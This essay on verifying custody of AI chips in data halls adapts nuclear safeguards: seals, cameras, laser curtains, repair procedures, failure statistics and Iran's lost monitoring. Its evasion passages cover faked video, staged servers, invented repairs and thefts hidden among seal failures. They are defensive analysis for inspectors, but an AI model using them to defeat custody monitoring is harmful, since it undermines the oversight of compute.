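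The IAEA also has a laser system that identifies individual uranium cylinders by tiny irregularities in their surfaces. Inspectors record each cylinder with a portable unit, and a fixed unit then recognises it as it moves between parts of the plant. If the same method worked on trays, a reader at the door of a spares store could identify which tray had passed, but not what was inside it.

### A laser curtain in front of the racks

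A laser curtain can be more selective than motion detection in an aisle, which responds to anyone who walks past. *Laser Curtain For Containment And Tracking* describes scanners on walls or railings that create a virtual box around the items. When an object larger than a set limit enters the box, the system records it and can raise an alarm or start a camera. It can also track objects moving within the area.

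In the example facility, the box could begin a few centimetres in front of the racks, so that walking down the aisle would not trigger it but reaching into a rack would. If only 20 of the 213 daily visits involved opening a rack, the reviewer's time would fall from seven hours to 40 minutes. The size limit would need to be set carefully, because one large enough to exclude a hand would also exclude a chip.

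Laser scanners can also monitor a door. *Using Laser Scanners as Smart Sensors to Detect and Categorize Entry/Exit Events* (Richir, Dransart and Buchet, 2017) describes two above the entrance to a plutonium store in a reprocessing plant. They are part of a set of instruments that lets the operator enter the store when no inspectors are present. Data hall staff would need to do the same many times a day, but the scanners might struggle to tell a trolley carrying a tray from one carrying tools. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is developing laser surveillance systems with built-in AI, which might help.

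### Synthetic video

An operator could replace the camera footage with AI-generated video, which is one reason Avellar and Grunewald rated remote inspection below an in-person visit. How easily an inspectorate could prevent this depends on where the fake video enters the system.

Signatures are a good defence against someone replacing footage between the camera and the reviewer. Even a realistic fake will fail the check unless the forger has the camera's key. Avellar and Grunewald would require each camera to hold an identity certificate in its hardware and to record the time and place with the footage. Signed video is also becoming available outside nuclear safeguards. Security Matters reports that ONVIF, an industry body for security equipment, has released open-source software for signing footage and tracing it back to its source.

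Signing a camera's images does not help if someone puts a false picture in front of the lens. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues pointed out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (2014) that someone could hold up a photograph of the scene and the camera would sign the resulting image as usual. A screen showing generated video would be more convincing because it could include technicians at work. Placing cameras in one another's view makes this harder, because someone would have to install the screens without appearing in any camera's images.

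Baldwin and colleagues also proposed shining spots of light into the scene, with unpredictable changes in colour, position and timing. Software would check that each spot appeared in the picture. In their laboratory set-up, a blue spot on a toolbox was visible even in a brightly lit room, but they had not yet automated the check. A forger might detect the light and add a matching spot to the false picture, so the software should accept a spot only if it appears almost immediately. In 2011, the IAEA was developing a laser range finder for the same problem. It could presumably reveal that what looked like the far end of an aisle was only a few centimetres from the lens.

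Unscripted requests, such as those in Avellar and Grunewald's video walkthroughs, give the operator less time to prepare a fake. They work only while faking a convincing response takes longer than carrying out the request, and that gap will shrink as video generators become faster. Signatures and distance measurements don't depend on how realistic a fake looks, so an inspectorate should rely more on them.

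Independent sensors make forgery more complicated still. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding a laser curtain to the cameras, so the operator would have to falsify both sets of data at once. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining tamper-evident cameras and door controls with attestation from the equipment in the data centre. If the four chips in a tray stopped responding while the pictures showed an empty aisle, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

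An operator can also stage the scene in front of the camera. Genuine, signed video of the dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme would have passed every test of the camera, so inspectors would still have to check the chips' identities.

### What the pictures could give away

Pictures of a data hall can reveal its layout, its hardware and how that hardware is connected. They also show the faces and routines of the staff, and perhaps the contents of any open screen. Competitors might want the technical details, while a foreign intelligence service could use the rest to plan a break-in or choose employees to recruit.

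The camera itself may be a bigger worry. It is a small computer, supplied by an outsider, and would sit a few metres from machines holding a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Cankaya warns that a malicious inspectorate could try to smuggle out secrets through an approved data connection, signals that escape the building, or the inspectors and guards.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard shows how strict an operator might want to be. It allows the protected network no outside connections, bans wireless devices from the most sensitive areas, and requires an escort at all times for visitors without the highest clearance. A foreign inspectorate's camera with a link to its headquarters would be very hard to reconcile with these rules, and so would unescorted maintenance visits. Thiergart also co-wrote the 2024 survey that recommended cameras inside data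 centres.

Some operators would accept being observed. Aarne argues that outside verification can increase customers' trust and help AI companies prove to regulators that they are meeting security requirements. That argument is weaker when a rival state does the inspecting.

### Keeping the secrets in the building

The simplest precaution is to restrict the view. Cameras can point at racks and doors, and the operator can move desks and screens elsewhere. A low-resolution picture may show a tray moving without making labels legible. A laser curtain could reveal even less, since inspectors need only the size and position of an object. But if a picture has too little detail to identify a technician, it may also fail to show whether the technician touched a seal.

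Another option is to store the pictures on site. IAEA inspectors already review some surveillance data at the facility. Cankaya's design goes further and keeps all records of computing work in the building, even in encrypted form. The inspectorate receives only a hash of each record, a short string of digits that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The inspectorate can later choose random records to be checked in a secure system on site, which discloses only what both sides have agreed.

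Cameras could work in much the same way. The example facility would send out only a 32-byte hash of each of its 380,000 daily pictures, about 12 megabytes a day in total, and nobody could reconstruct the scene from the hashes. Inspectors would view a sample of the pictures in a room at the site and take away only their conclusions. They would learn of a theft later than with a live feed, but visits every two months would still meet the timeliness goal suggested earlier for missing chips.

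Less information would leave the data hall if the equipment sent only alarms, as Cankaya proposes for the sensors that detect suspicious radio and sound signals. A camera could do this if its software could identify suspicious activity. It would also have to send a regular signal that all was well, so that inspectors could tell an uneventful day from a broken camera. To stop a malicious device from hiding a message in the timing of these signals, the operator could hold them and release them on a fixed schedule. But the inspectorate would be relying on software whose mistakes it couldn't discover without seeing the pictures.

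Both sides could inspect the equipment before installation, which works best for simple devices. Cankaya would have both parties check the radio and sound sensors, but would never trust a device containing chips made by the other side, even after inspection. A digital camera contains chips, so the same objection would apply if the other side made them.

Random checks would not protect the operator much either. Suppose the inspectorate delivers 160 cameras, and the operator takes apart 18 at random and installs the other 142. If one of the 160 contains a hidden transmitter, the operator has only an 11% chance of finding it. Sampling works well for chip inspectors because a serious theft involves many chips, whereas a spy may need only one camera.

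The operator would be safer assuming that any camera might be malicious and controlling what comes out of it. The camera's only connection could run through equipment the operator had built, which would pass on only hashes or alarms in an agreed format. Shielding would have to block radio signals. Old cameras would stay in the building until both sides had watched their memory being destroyed.

The operator would also want to see what the cameras had recorded. The IAEA's current camera uses public-key signatures, so an inspectorate and a state can share one camera and both can check its pictures without being able to forge them. In 2009, the IAEA introduced an automated system that releases a facility's data to national authorities only after the operator or state has submitted its declaration. A data-centre operator could likewise report each tray movement before receiving the pictures,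 which would prevent it from adjusting its report to match them.

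## How can chips be repaired, replaced and cooled while under custody?

Repairs will probably account for most of the tray movements an operator has to report. They also make seals less useful in a running hall, because a sealed rack can be left out of the count only until a technician needs to open it.

### Faults are common and replacements are rare

The replacement rate of about 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff there replaced four of 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. The estimate of roughly 450 replacements a year at the example facility (454 in the calculations below) is therefore based on six replacements in about 1,340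 chip-years of service.

Six replacements are too few to give a precise failure rate. If chips fail at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.97%, or about 165 to 980 chips a year in the example. The H100s alone had a rate of 0.8%, but that figure is based on only two replaced chips. Delta's GPUs were busy only 41% to 51% of the time on average, and a company training large models would keep its chips busier.

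The same GPUs logged 16,642 critical errors, or nearly 2,800 for every replacement. Almost two-thirds of these were memory-management errors, which software bugs can cause. Most of the others call for resetting the GPU or restarting the machine. One such recovery kept a machine out of use for 19 hours but required no new hardware.

Reports from large training runs give much higher rates because they count interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's data that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, which would be about 80 a day in the example facility. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the rate for an H100 at one failure per 50,000 hours, or about 48 a day. Newer chips don't seem to fail much less often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failure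 events in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200s, which are from the same Blackwell generation as the chips in the example racks. That rate would be about 62 a day in the example facility.

Most of these events don't require a new chip. Salpekar and colleagues break down by cause 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. About 32% came from the GPUs and their memory, 18% from devices on the servers' internal connections (including some drives and GPUs), 5% from network switches and cables, and 4% from drives. The cooling system caused two interruptions. Another 37 involved corrupted or invalid numbers, and engineers traced all of them to seven machines, so one bad part can account for many faults.

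Restarting the training processes often fixes a failure without anyone opening the hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which this could resolve 73% of failures. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, only 22.7% of failures ended with a restart on the same hardware, but many of the rest may have needed only a reset, which doesn't involve opening anything either.

Other parts of a rack also fail. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that the copper backplane connecting the trays in a GB200 rack was still unreliable after extensive testing. Replacing part of it could mean unplugging several trays of healthy chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of its node failures to power faults. It attributes most faults in GPU-to-GPU links to the switches, which sit in their own trays. Cables may need attention more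 often than chips. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches failed each month at the Chinese company Alibaba. With one such link per chip, the example facility would have about 690 link failures a year.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites the most useful high estimate, IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If these rates applied to trays, between 504 and 1,260 of the 25,200 trays would fail each month.

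### How long the seals would stay intact

If technicians open each rack at random λ times a year on average, the share of racks with an intact seal after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The same formula works for trays. For each row, the table assumes that every event leads someone to open one tray and the rack that holds it.

| Assumption | Openings a year | Openings per rack a year | Rack seals intact after a month | Tray seals intact after a month |
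|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip replacements at Delta's rate | 454 | 0.3 | 97% | More than 99% |
| 2% of trays fail each month | 6,048 | 4.3 | 70% | 98% |
| 5% of trays fail each month | 15,120 | 10.8 | 41% | 95% |
| Every interruption at Meta's rate | About 29,500 | 21 | 17% | 91% |

The last row is an upper bound, since many interruptions can be fixed in software. At Delta's rate, inspectors who came every two months would find about 95% of rack seals intact and have to recount only about 75 racks. If 5% of trays failed each month, they would find only 17% of rack seals intact, and those seals would save them little work. At that same failure rate, about 90% of tray seals would be intact. Tray seals also stay intact when a technician opens the rack to work on a cable or switch.

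In practice, somewhat more rack seals would probably stay intact than the formula predicts, because faults cluster in a few machines. At Lablup, three of 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job, although some of those decisions were precautionary. If half of the openings in the 5% row fell on one-twentieth of the racks, 59% of rack seals would still be intact after a month, rather than 41%.

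An operator with spare capacity can also let repairs wait. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a system that can run four large jobs on 128 blocks of 64 chips, with 16 more blocks as spares. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that experienced cloud providers keep 2% to 6% of their machines as spares. In the example, that would be about 500 to 1,500 trays, already installed and sealed, that could take over from failed trays without anyone opening a rack.

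Technicians could then do all repairs in one weekly session. At Delta's rate, a session would involve about nine trays. Each would wait three or four days on average, so only about four would be idle at any time, and one inspector could attend in person. At the 5% rate, a session would involve about 290 trays. If each repair took an hour, attending them all would occupy more than seven full-time inspectors at this site alone, so technicians would have to do most repairs without an inspector present.

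Delaying a repair does more harm when the fault affects other trays. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that problems in racks like the GB200 NVL72 can extend to several connected trays and may need coordinated management. An agreement should therefore let the operator make urgent repairs ahead of schedule.

### Swapping one tray

Suppose a chip in one of the sealed trays keeps failing. The quickest repair is to replace the whole tray and deal with the chip later at a bench. A procedure for doing this under custody could run as follows:

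1. The operator tries a reset. If the fault returns, the operator sends the inspectorate a notice with the tray's position, the serial numbers of its four chips, the fault, the technician's name and the planned time. The inspectorate attends a random selection of repairs.
2. The chips that still work answer a fresh challenge with their secret keys, which gives evidence of their presence just before the tray is opened.
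3. The technician photographs the tray's seal with the inspectorate's reader. If it doesn't match the reference pictures, work stops until an inspector has examined it.
4. In view of the aisle cameras, the technician cuts the seal, puts it in a numbered bag, disconnects the coolant hoses and slides out the tray.
5. The technician checks the seal on a boxed spare, opens the box in front of a camera and fits the spare tray into the empty slot.
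6. The four new chips answer a challenge, and the inspectorate compares their identities with its list of sealed spares.
7. The technician attaches a new seal and photographs it as the reference for the next check.
8. The registry records that the spare has moved to the rack and the old tray to the repair bench. The site's total stays the same.
9. At the bench, under an overhead camera, the technician opens the old tray, records the failed chip's serial number and replaces its circuit board. Once all four chips have answered a challenge, the tray goes into a sealed box as a spare. The failed board goes into another.

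A bench also helps because cameras can't see inside a closed tray. Technicians would open trays in only one or two places, where a camera could film the boards from directly above. They should box spare trays individually, because taking one from a sealed crate of 18 would put the other 17 in doubt.

Failed chips are the hardest to identify, because a chip that won't start can't respond to a challenge. Four of the six GPUs that Delta's staff replaced wouldn't start. An operator could hand over a broken chip bought elsewhere, with a copied label, and keep the real one. The inspectorate could make this harder by photographing fine details of each chip's surface when it enters the registry, and sending some failed chips to a laboratory to be compared with the photographs.

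Some faulty chips start normally and answer every challenge but occasionally produce wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues report that investigations of such numerical faults took several hours to several days. An inspector couldn't repeat that work for every repair, so the inspectorate would have to accept the operator's word that a chip was faulty and concentrate on where it went next.

Each repair also removes a working chip, because the GPUs in these racks are mounted in pairs on shared modules, as *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes for the GB300. At Delta's rate, repairs in the example facility would remove about 900 chips a year from their trays, and roughly half of them would still work.

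Repairs are an obvious cover for theft, especially where the normal failure rate is high. At Delta's rate, invented repairs would soon stand out in the records. But at the 5% rate, 1,000 invented repairs would add only 7% to the year's total, which an operator could plausibly blame on a bad batch or a hot summer. The inspectorate should therefore spend the first few months measuring each site's failure rate, and compare sites that use the same model of chip.

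### What happens to failed chips

A failed chip should stay on the operator's inventory until someone independent confirms what happened to it. Usually the operator will want to return it to the manufacturer, which may repair it, replace it under warranty or study the fault. The operator would first remove any drives that might hold customers' data or model weights. The board would then travel in its sealed box, and the manufacturer would check the seal and serial number on arrival and report both to the registry. If the manufacturer repaired the board and sold it to someone else, the registry would record the new owner.

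That arrangement may satisfy an export regulator with authority over the manufacturer. Under a treaty, a rival state would have less reason to believe an American company's receipt for chips from an American data centre. The alternative is witnessed destruction. Baker points out that an operator could falsely report having melted chips, and suggests destroying them by a specified procedure, with inspectors present and unattended surveillance equipment recording.

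Baker also suggests storing chips until they are obsolete. This would be easy at Delta's rate, since five years of failures would produce only about 2,300 boards. At the 5% rate, with one discarded board for every failure, the store would receive about 15,000 boards a year. Together, a year's boards would hold 30% as many chips as the whole facility. No operator would accept that, so most boards would have to be sent for repair.

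### When a seal has to be cut at once

Any staff member on duty should be free to cut a seal to protect people or equipment, without sending notice first. Otherwise, someone worried about breaching an agreement might hesitate while coolant leaked onto live electronics.

Once the danger had passed, the operator would have to report the opening within, say, an hour, keep the cut seal, and leave anything removed from the rack in a marked area in view of a camera. Inspectors would then check all 72 chips, or only those in opened trays if the other tray seals were intact. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2025) notes that the IAEA does follow-up work when a seal is accidentally damaged or a camera is obstructed at a nuclear plant.

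An operator might falsely report a leak to get a rack opened. Inspectors could check the report against leak sensor readings, the amount of coolant lost and camera pictures. They could also count the emergencies at each site. Cooling faults caused only 0.3% of the interruptions in Meta's training job, although racks with hoses to every tray may well leak more often. Shut-off valves and power switches outside the sealed doors would let staff stop many leaks without cutting a seal.

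### What cooling requires

The cooling method determines how tightly anyone can enclose a rack. According to Patel and Nishball, a GB200 chip draws about 1,200 watts, so the 72 chips in a rack give off about 86 kilowatts. The volume of coolant needed each second is

*Q* = *P* / (ρ*c*Δ*T*)

where *P* is the heat to remove, ρ the coolant's density, *c* the heat that warms a kilogram of it by one degree, and Δ*T* its rise in temperature. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, the rack needs about 7 cubic metres of air a second but only about 2 litres of water.

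To get that much air through a rack 60 cm wide and 2 metres high, fans would have to move air at 6 metres a second across the whole front. Air cooling therefore suits less dense racks. Their doors need large areas of mesh at the front and back, with holes too small for a hand or a chip. Inspectors would have to check the mesh for cuts, and someone could still push a thin tool or cable through the holes. Staff should be able to clean the dust filters from outside. The fans are usually inside the servers, so replacing one would mean opening a seal.

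Liquid cooling is much easier to combine with containment. A pipe about 5 cm wide can carry 2 litres of water a second at a flow speed of one metre a second, so the enclosure needs one opening for the supply and another for the return. Some vents have to remain, because fans still cool parts such as drives and power supplies in current racks. The pumps, filters and heat exchangers can stand outside the sealed volume, where technicians can service them without touching a seal, but the hoses, couplings and metal plates on the chips have to be inside. Couplings that close automatically when disconnected let a technician remove one tray while the others keep running.

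Inspectors can also measure how much heat a rack is producing by placing a meter on the coolant pipes outside it to record the coolant's flow and rise in temperature. This would be a good check on a rack that was supposed to be switched off, but a poor way to count chips, because losing a tray would reduce the rack's maximum heat output by less than 5 kilowatts, and the output changes with the workload anyway.

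Immersion cooling puts the servers in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. For an inspector, the tank would be rather like a spent fuel pond, because everything has to come out through the top. Lifting out a wet server is slow enough for a camera to record easily. A single seal on the lid could cover the whole tank, but opening it for one repair would leave inspectors unsure about every server inside. Seals on individual servers would avoid that if inspectors could read them in the liquid and they could survive there for years, though adhesive labels might come loose.

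All of this is easier if the manufacturer plans for it. Whitlock says that brackets, cable routes and sealing points are usually cheap to add early in a nuclear plant's design but expensive once the plant exists. In one of his examples, the buyer of a dry store for spent fuel makes safeguards part of the tender, and the winning supplier includes features that make seals easy to attach, check and replace. A large buyer of AI chips could ask for a hole through each tray's handle and the rack's frame, and for valves outside the doors. Manufacturers redesign their racks often, so they have many chances to add such features. For example, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe a new compute tray for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks that has no cables.

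### Reactors that refuel while running

The CANDU reactor is a precedent for tracking items in a plant that runs continuously. Its operator replaces fuel without shutting the reactor down, and inspectors can't reach the fuel until it arrives in the cooling pond. According to Whitlock, from the late 1970s Canadian-supported research produced detectors that count the fuel on its way to the pond, and these detectors became part of the standard design.

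A data hall could use the same principle. Inspectors would leave the racks running, count trays at the few places where trays must pass, such as the spares store and the hall's exits, and compare the count with the registry. Even at the 5% rate, about 41 trays would fail each day, which is a manageable number to count.

The comparison fails because the counter used for radioactive bundles would not work for trays of chips. A detector can count the bundles without relying on anything the operator supplies, and heavy machinery has to move them along a fixed route. Trays can be moved without that machinery or route, and a counter would have to either read a tag, which a thief could move to another tray, or query the chips, which takes power and cooling.

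### Iran's spare centrifuges

Chips resemble centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, more closely than they resemble nuclear fuel. Centrifuges and chips are both countable items that run continuously and sometimes break. Spares can also be used to add capacity, which was a concern in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers.

The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Iran had to store its surplus machines under continuous IAEA monitoring and could take out an IR-1 only to replace one that had failed or been damaged. If the stock of IR-1s fell to 500, Iran could make more, but no faster than the average monthly failure rate, and it could not raise the stock above 500. According to Baker, centrifuge stores and other sites newly covered by the deal were monitored by methods that included, depending on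 the site, containment and surveillance, counting and numbering the items, and daily inspections.

These rules would transfer well to an agreement that limited the number of chips at a site. Spares would stay under seal, each one withdrawn would have to match a failed part, and the operator could buy new ones only as fast as old ones failed. But the permitted stock would have to be a smaller share of the total than Iran's. Iran's 500 spare machines were about a tenth of the number enriching at Natanz, and a tenth of the chips at the example facility would be 10,000.

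Delivery times would be a better basis for the limit. At Delta's rate, the facility would use about 38 boards a month. If replacements took three months to arrive, a stock of 150 would cover normal demand with some margin. That is 300 chips, well below the loss of 1,000 that the inspectorate in the example wants to detect. If 5% of trays failed each month and one failure in ten needed a new board, the stock would need to be about 440 boards, or 880 chips, which is uncomfortably close to 1,000.

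Linking purchases to failures also gives an operator a reason to exaggerate the failure rate. The inspectorate could counter this by approving a new board only after the operator hands over an old one and inspectors confirm its identity. Failed chips still need custody as much as spares do, because a chip that can no longer communicate reliably with the other 71 in its rack could still run smaller jobs.

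Replacing like with like would be harder for chips than for centrifuges. Iran could keep making the IR-1, but an operator with a four-year-old rack may find that the manufacturer no longer sells the same chip. If the replacement is twice as fast, the number of chips stays the same while the site's computing power grows. An agreement could count computing power instead, or require manufacturers to keep making old models for repairs, though they would probably resist that requirement.

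Iran's enrichment was also concentrated at a couple of sites, whereas AI chips are spread over hundreds. The rules for spares worked only until Iran stopped allowing the monitoring.

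## What happens when continuity of knowledge is lost?

Iran ended the monitoring deliberately, but a custody record can also break by accident, when a camera fails, a trolley catches on a seal, or the power goes off. Everything may still be in place afterwards, but inspectors can't know that without checking.

### How the record breaks

Suppose every rack in the example facility has a seal, and a camera at each end of every aisle covers the whole aisle. The number of chips in doubt after a break in continuity depends on which seals or cameras failed and which were still working.

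| What happens | Chips in doubt | Evidence that might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One aisle camera fails | None, if the opposite camera works | The opposite camera, the rack seals |
| A trolley tears off a rack seal | 72 | Aisle cameras, any tray seals |
| A technician swaps a tray without notice | 4 if the other trays have intact seals, otherwise 72 | Aisle cameras, repair records, the old tray |
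| A power cut outlasts the batteries | Up to 100,800 | Passive seals, guards at the exits |
| The operator refuses access | Up to 100,800 | Anything the equipment still transmits |

The IAEA usually looks for other evidence first and re-verifies the items only if that evidence is missing or inconclusive. For example, if a camera on a fuel route stops for a day, a radiation detector beside it may still show that no fuel passed. For nuclear material, re-verification also means repeating some of the measurements.

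Some material, such as spent fuel in a closed cask, is very difficult to remeasure. So the IAEA covers each plausible removal route with two independent devices that don't share a weakness, such as two different types of seal, or a seal and a camera. If one device fails, the other preserves the record. The IAEA glossary calls this dual containment and surveillance.

### Two devices and one power cut

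Suppose each rack seal has a 1% chance of failing without tampering in the two months between visits. An average of 14 of the 1,400 seals would then fail between visits. Fourteen racks hold 1,008 chips, so ordinary failures would repeatedly put in doubt about as many chips as would be missing in the loss the inspectorate is trying to detect.

If each rack has a second, independent device with the same failure rate, both fail with probability *p*². The expected number of breaks falls to *Np*², or 0.14 per period, which is about one every 14 months. About 28 of the 2,800 devices would fail in each period, so technicians would make more repairs, but hardly any of those failures would require a recount.

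This calculation no longer holds if both devices draw power from the same supply. A power cut that outlasted their batteries would disable all 1,400 pairs at once. If *c* is the chance of such a cut in any period, the expected number of breaks becomes

*N*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*²)

With *c* also at 1%, the answer is about 14.1, so on average the pairs are no better than single seals. The breaks would also come all at once, so after perhaps sixteen years with hardly any, inspectors would have 100,800 chips to re-verify.

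A passive seal needs no power, so pairing one with a camera avoids this problem. Other shared causes, such as a fire, a bad software update or a technician who knows how to defeat both devices, are harder to remove. If a tenth of each device's failures also affected its partner, the expected number of breaks would rise from 0.14 to about 1.5 per period.

Chips are much easier to re-verify than fuel in a cask. If 14 rack seals failed, inspectors could query all 1,008 chips electronically and examine one chip from each rack by hand in about a day. Saving that day's work would hardly justify a second device on every running rack. Paired devices make more sense for crates of stored chips, which can't respond to queries while switched off.

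Pairing two devices cannot preserve continuity of knowledge when the operator refuses access, because the operator can block every device at once, as Iran did in 2022.

### Iran's centrifuge workshops, 2015 to 2022

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors checked Iran's uranium and also continuously monitored the equipment that made two centrifuge parts, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The parts were rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside the machine, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of tube. Counting them limited how many centrifuges Iran could assemble in secret. Like chips, the parts are manufactured items that emit no radiation of their own.

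The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance a year later. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped implementing its commitments altogether. It agreed to leave the monitoring equipment running, with the recordings stored in Iran under IAEA seal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that inspectors could service the equipment every three months, and that the recordings were meant to let them recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal. Until then, inspectors could not view the recordings.

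That arrangement lost part of its value in June 2021, when an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. Iran didn't allow replacements until December, and the IAEA could not be certain whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime. A data centre that kept all its camera pictures on site to protect its secrets would run the same risk, even if it sent hashes to the inspectorate, because a destroyed picture can't be recovered from its hash.

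The IAEA and Iran managed another change without a gap in monitoring. In April 2022, Iran wanted to use some sealed machines at Natanz to make rotor tubes and bellows. The IAEA finished installing cameras there on 12 April and only then removed the seals (IAEA, 2022).

Two months later, Iran asked for the removal of all equipment that went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement. Between 9 and 11 June, inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that around 40 cameras would stay under the ordinary agreement. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the window for reconstructing the record was "very, very small". The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks and the old recordings stayed under seal.

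By September 2022, more than 12 weeks had passed. The IAEA's report for that month, also called *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), set out the steps needed to rebuild the record. Iran would have to hand over all its records, and inspectors would have to confirm that they were consistent, establish whether the sealed recordings were complete and accurate, and apply extra safeguards measures. Even then, the IAEA expected considerable difficulty confirming Iran's declared centrifuge inventory. It could also no longer monitor the stored IR-1 centrifuges that Iran could withdraw to replace failed ones, so it could not check the rule on spares.

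The IAEA later concluded that it would never recover its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made. Inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but that would not reveal how many others a workshop had made while it was unmonitored.

### The strikes of 2025 and their aftermath

The IAEA still had regular access to the enrichment plants and their uranium. Its inspectors visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz the next day. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

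The IAEA stopped inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA had now lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium as well as the centrifuges. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg.

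The uranium may not be where inspectors last saw it. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that, as the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and promised to explain them in due time. Unlike the record of centrifuge production, the uranium record could still be at least partly rebuilt, because inspectors could find and measure whatever had survived.

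The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes an attempt to restart inspections. In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for inspections and notifications, including at the bombed sites. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the same day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran. By the end of February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but none of the bombed ones.

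The IAEA relied on commercial satellite images to monitor the Iranian nuclear sites its inspectors couldn't enter. The images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and activity at the damaged enrichment plants. Without access, the agency couldn't confirm what the activity was for.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and verification stopped once more. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June, but not to any of the other facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, lists what the agency could not verify, including the size of the uranium stockpile, the inventory of centrifuges and whether Iran had stopped enriching.

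The newest IAEA report, which member states received on 13 November, describes little improvement. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) adds that inspectors visited Bushehr again in September. It describes Bushehr as the only site they have inspected since June 2025, but the IAEA's February report records visits to other undamaged sites.

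Inspectors should normally verify such highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026, they had not done so for 17 months.

### What a recount of chips would restore

After a complete loss of monitoring at the example facility, inspectors could query every running chip in an afternoon and examine the usual random sample by hand. If everything matched the list of declared chips, they would again know that those chips were present. The result would be as reliable as the original count, provided the list came from a source the operator didn't control, such as the manufacturer's register.

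A break in monitoring would be far more serious at a chip factory than at a data centre. If a factory went unmonitored for six months, as the Karaj workshop did, it could make chips that never appeared on any register. Recounting the chips in every declared data centre would not reveal them. If an inspectorate can afford paired devices in only a few places, factories should therefore take priority over data halls.

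Even a perfect recount cannot show how anyone used the chips during the gap. Reactor fuel changes composition with use, so measurements can reveal something of its history, but a chip holds no comparable record of past calculations. With all 100,800 chips, an operator could perform 1,000 chip-years of computation in less than four days. An electricity meter outside the hall might show that the racks were busy during the gap, but they are busy most of the time.

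During a long gap, an operator could also tamper with the chips by attaching hidden equipment to a circuit board, changing a chip's firmware or extracting its secret key. Attestation is therefore weaker evidence after a gap than before it. Even a laboratory might find no trace of a careful extraction, so the inspectorate could give the chips new keys, but that would help only if the hardware was still trustworthy.

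Extracting a key probably takes a long time, so a two-hour gap at one rack is much less worrying than two months without access to the whole hall. A recount may be enough after a short gap, but after a long one the inspectorate might have to treat the affected chips as present but no longer trusted, and stop relying on them to report their own location or use.

### Telling a fault from cheating

A thief can hide broken seals among accidental failures by spreading the thefts out. If 14 accidental failures are expected in each two-month period, the actual number would usually be between about 7 and 21. A thief who broke the seals on another 14 racks all at once would raise the total to around 28, which would stand out. Taking the same racks over a year would add only two or three failures per period, which nobody would notice.

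Pairing devices makes this much harder. With 0.14 double failures expected per period, two or more would occur by chance in less than 1% of periods. This is probably the best argument for putting a second device on running racks, since the extra device saves little labour.

But an inspectorate that watched 200 sites of this size, with six periods a year, would have 1,200 chances a year to see a double failure by coincidence. It should expect about eleven a year even if no site cheated, so a double failure should trigger only an investigation.

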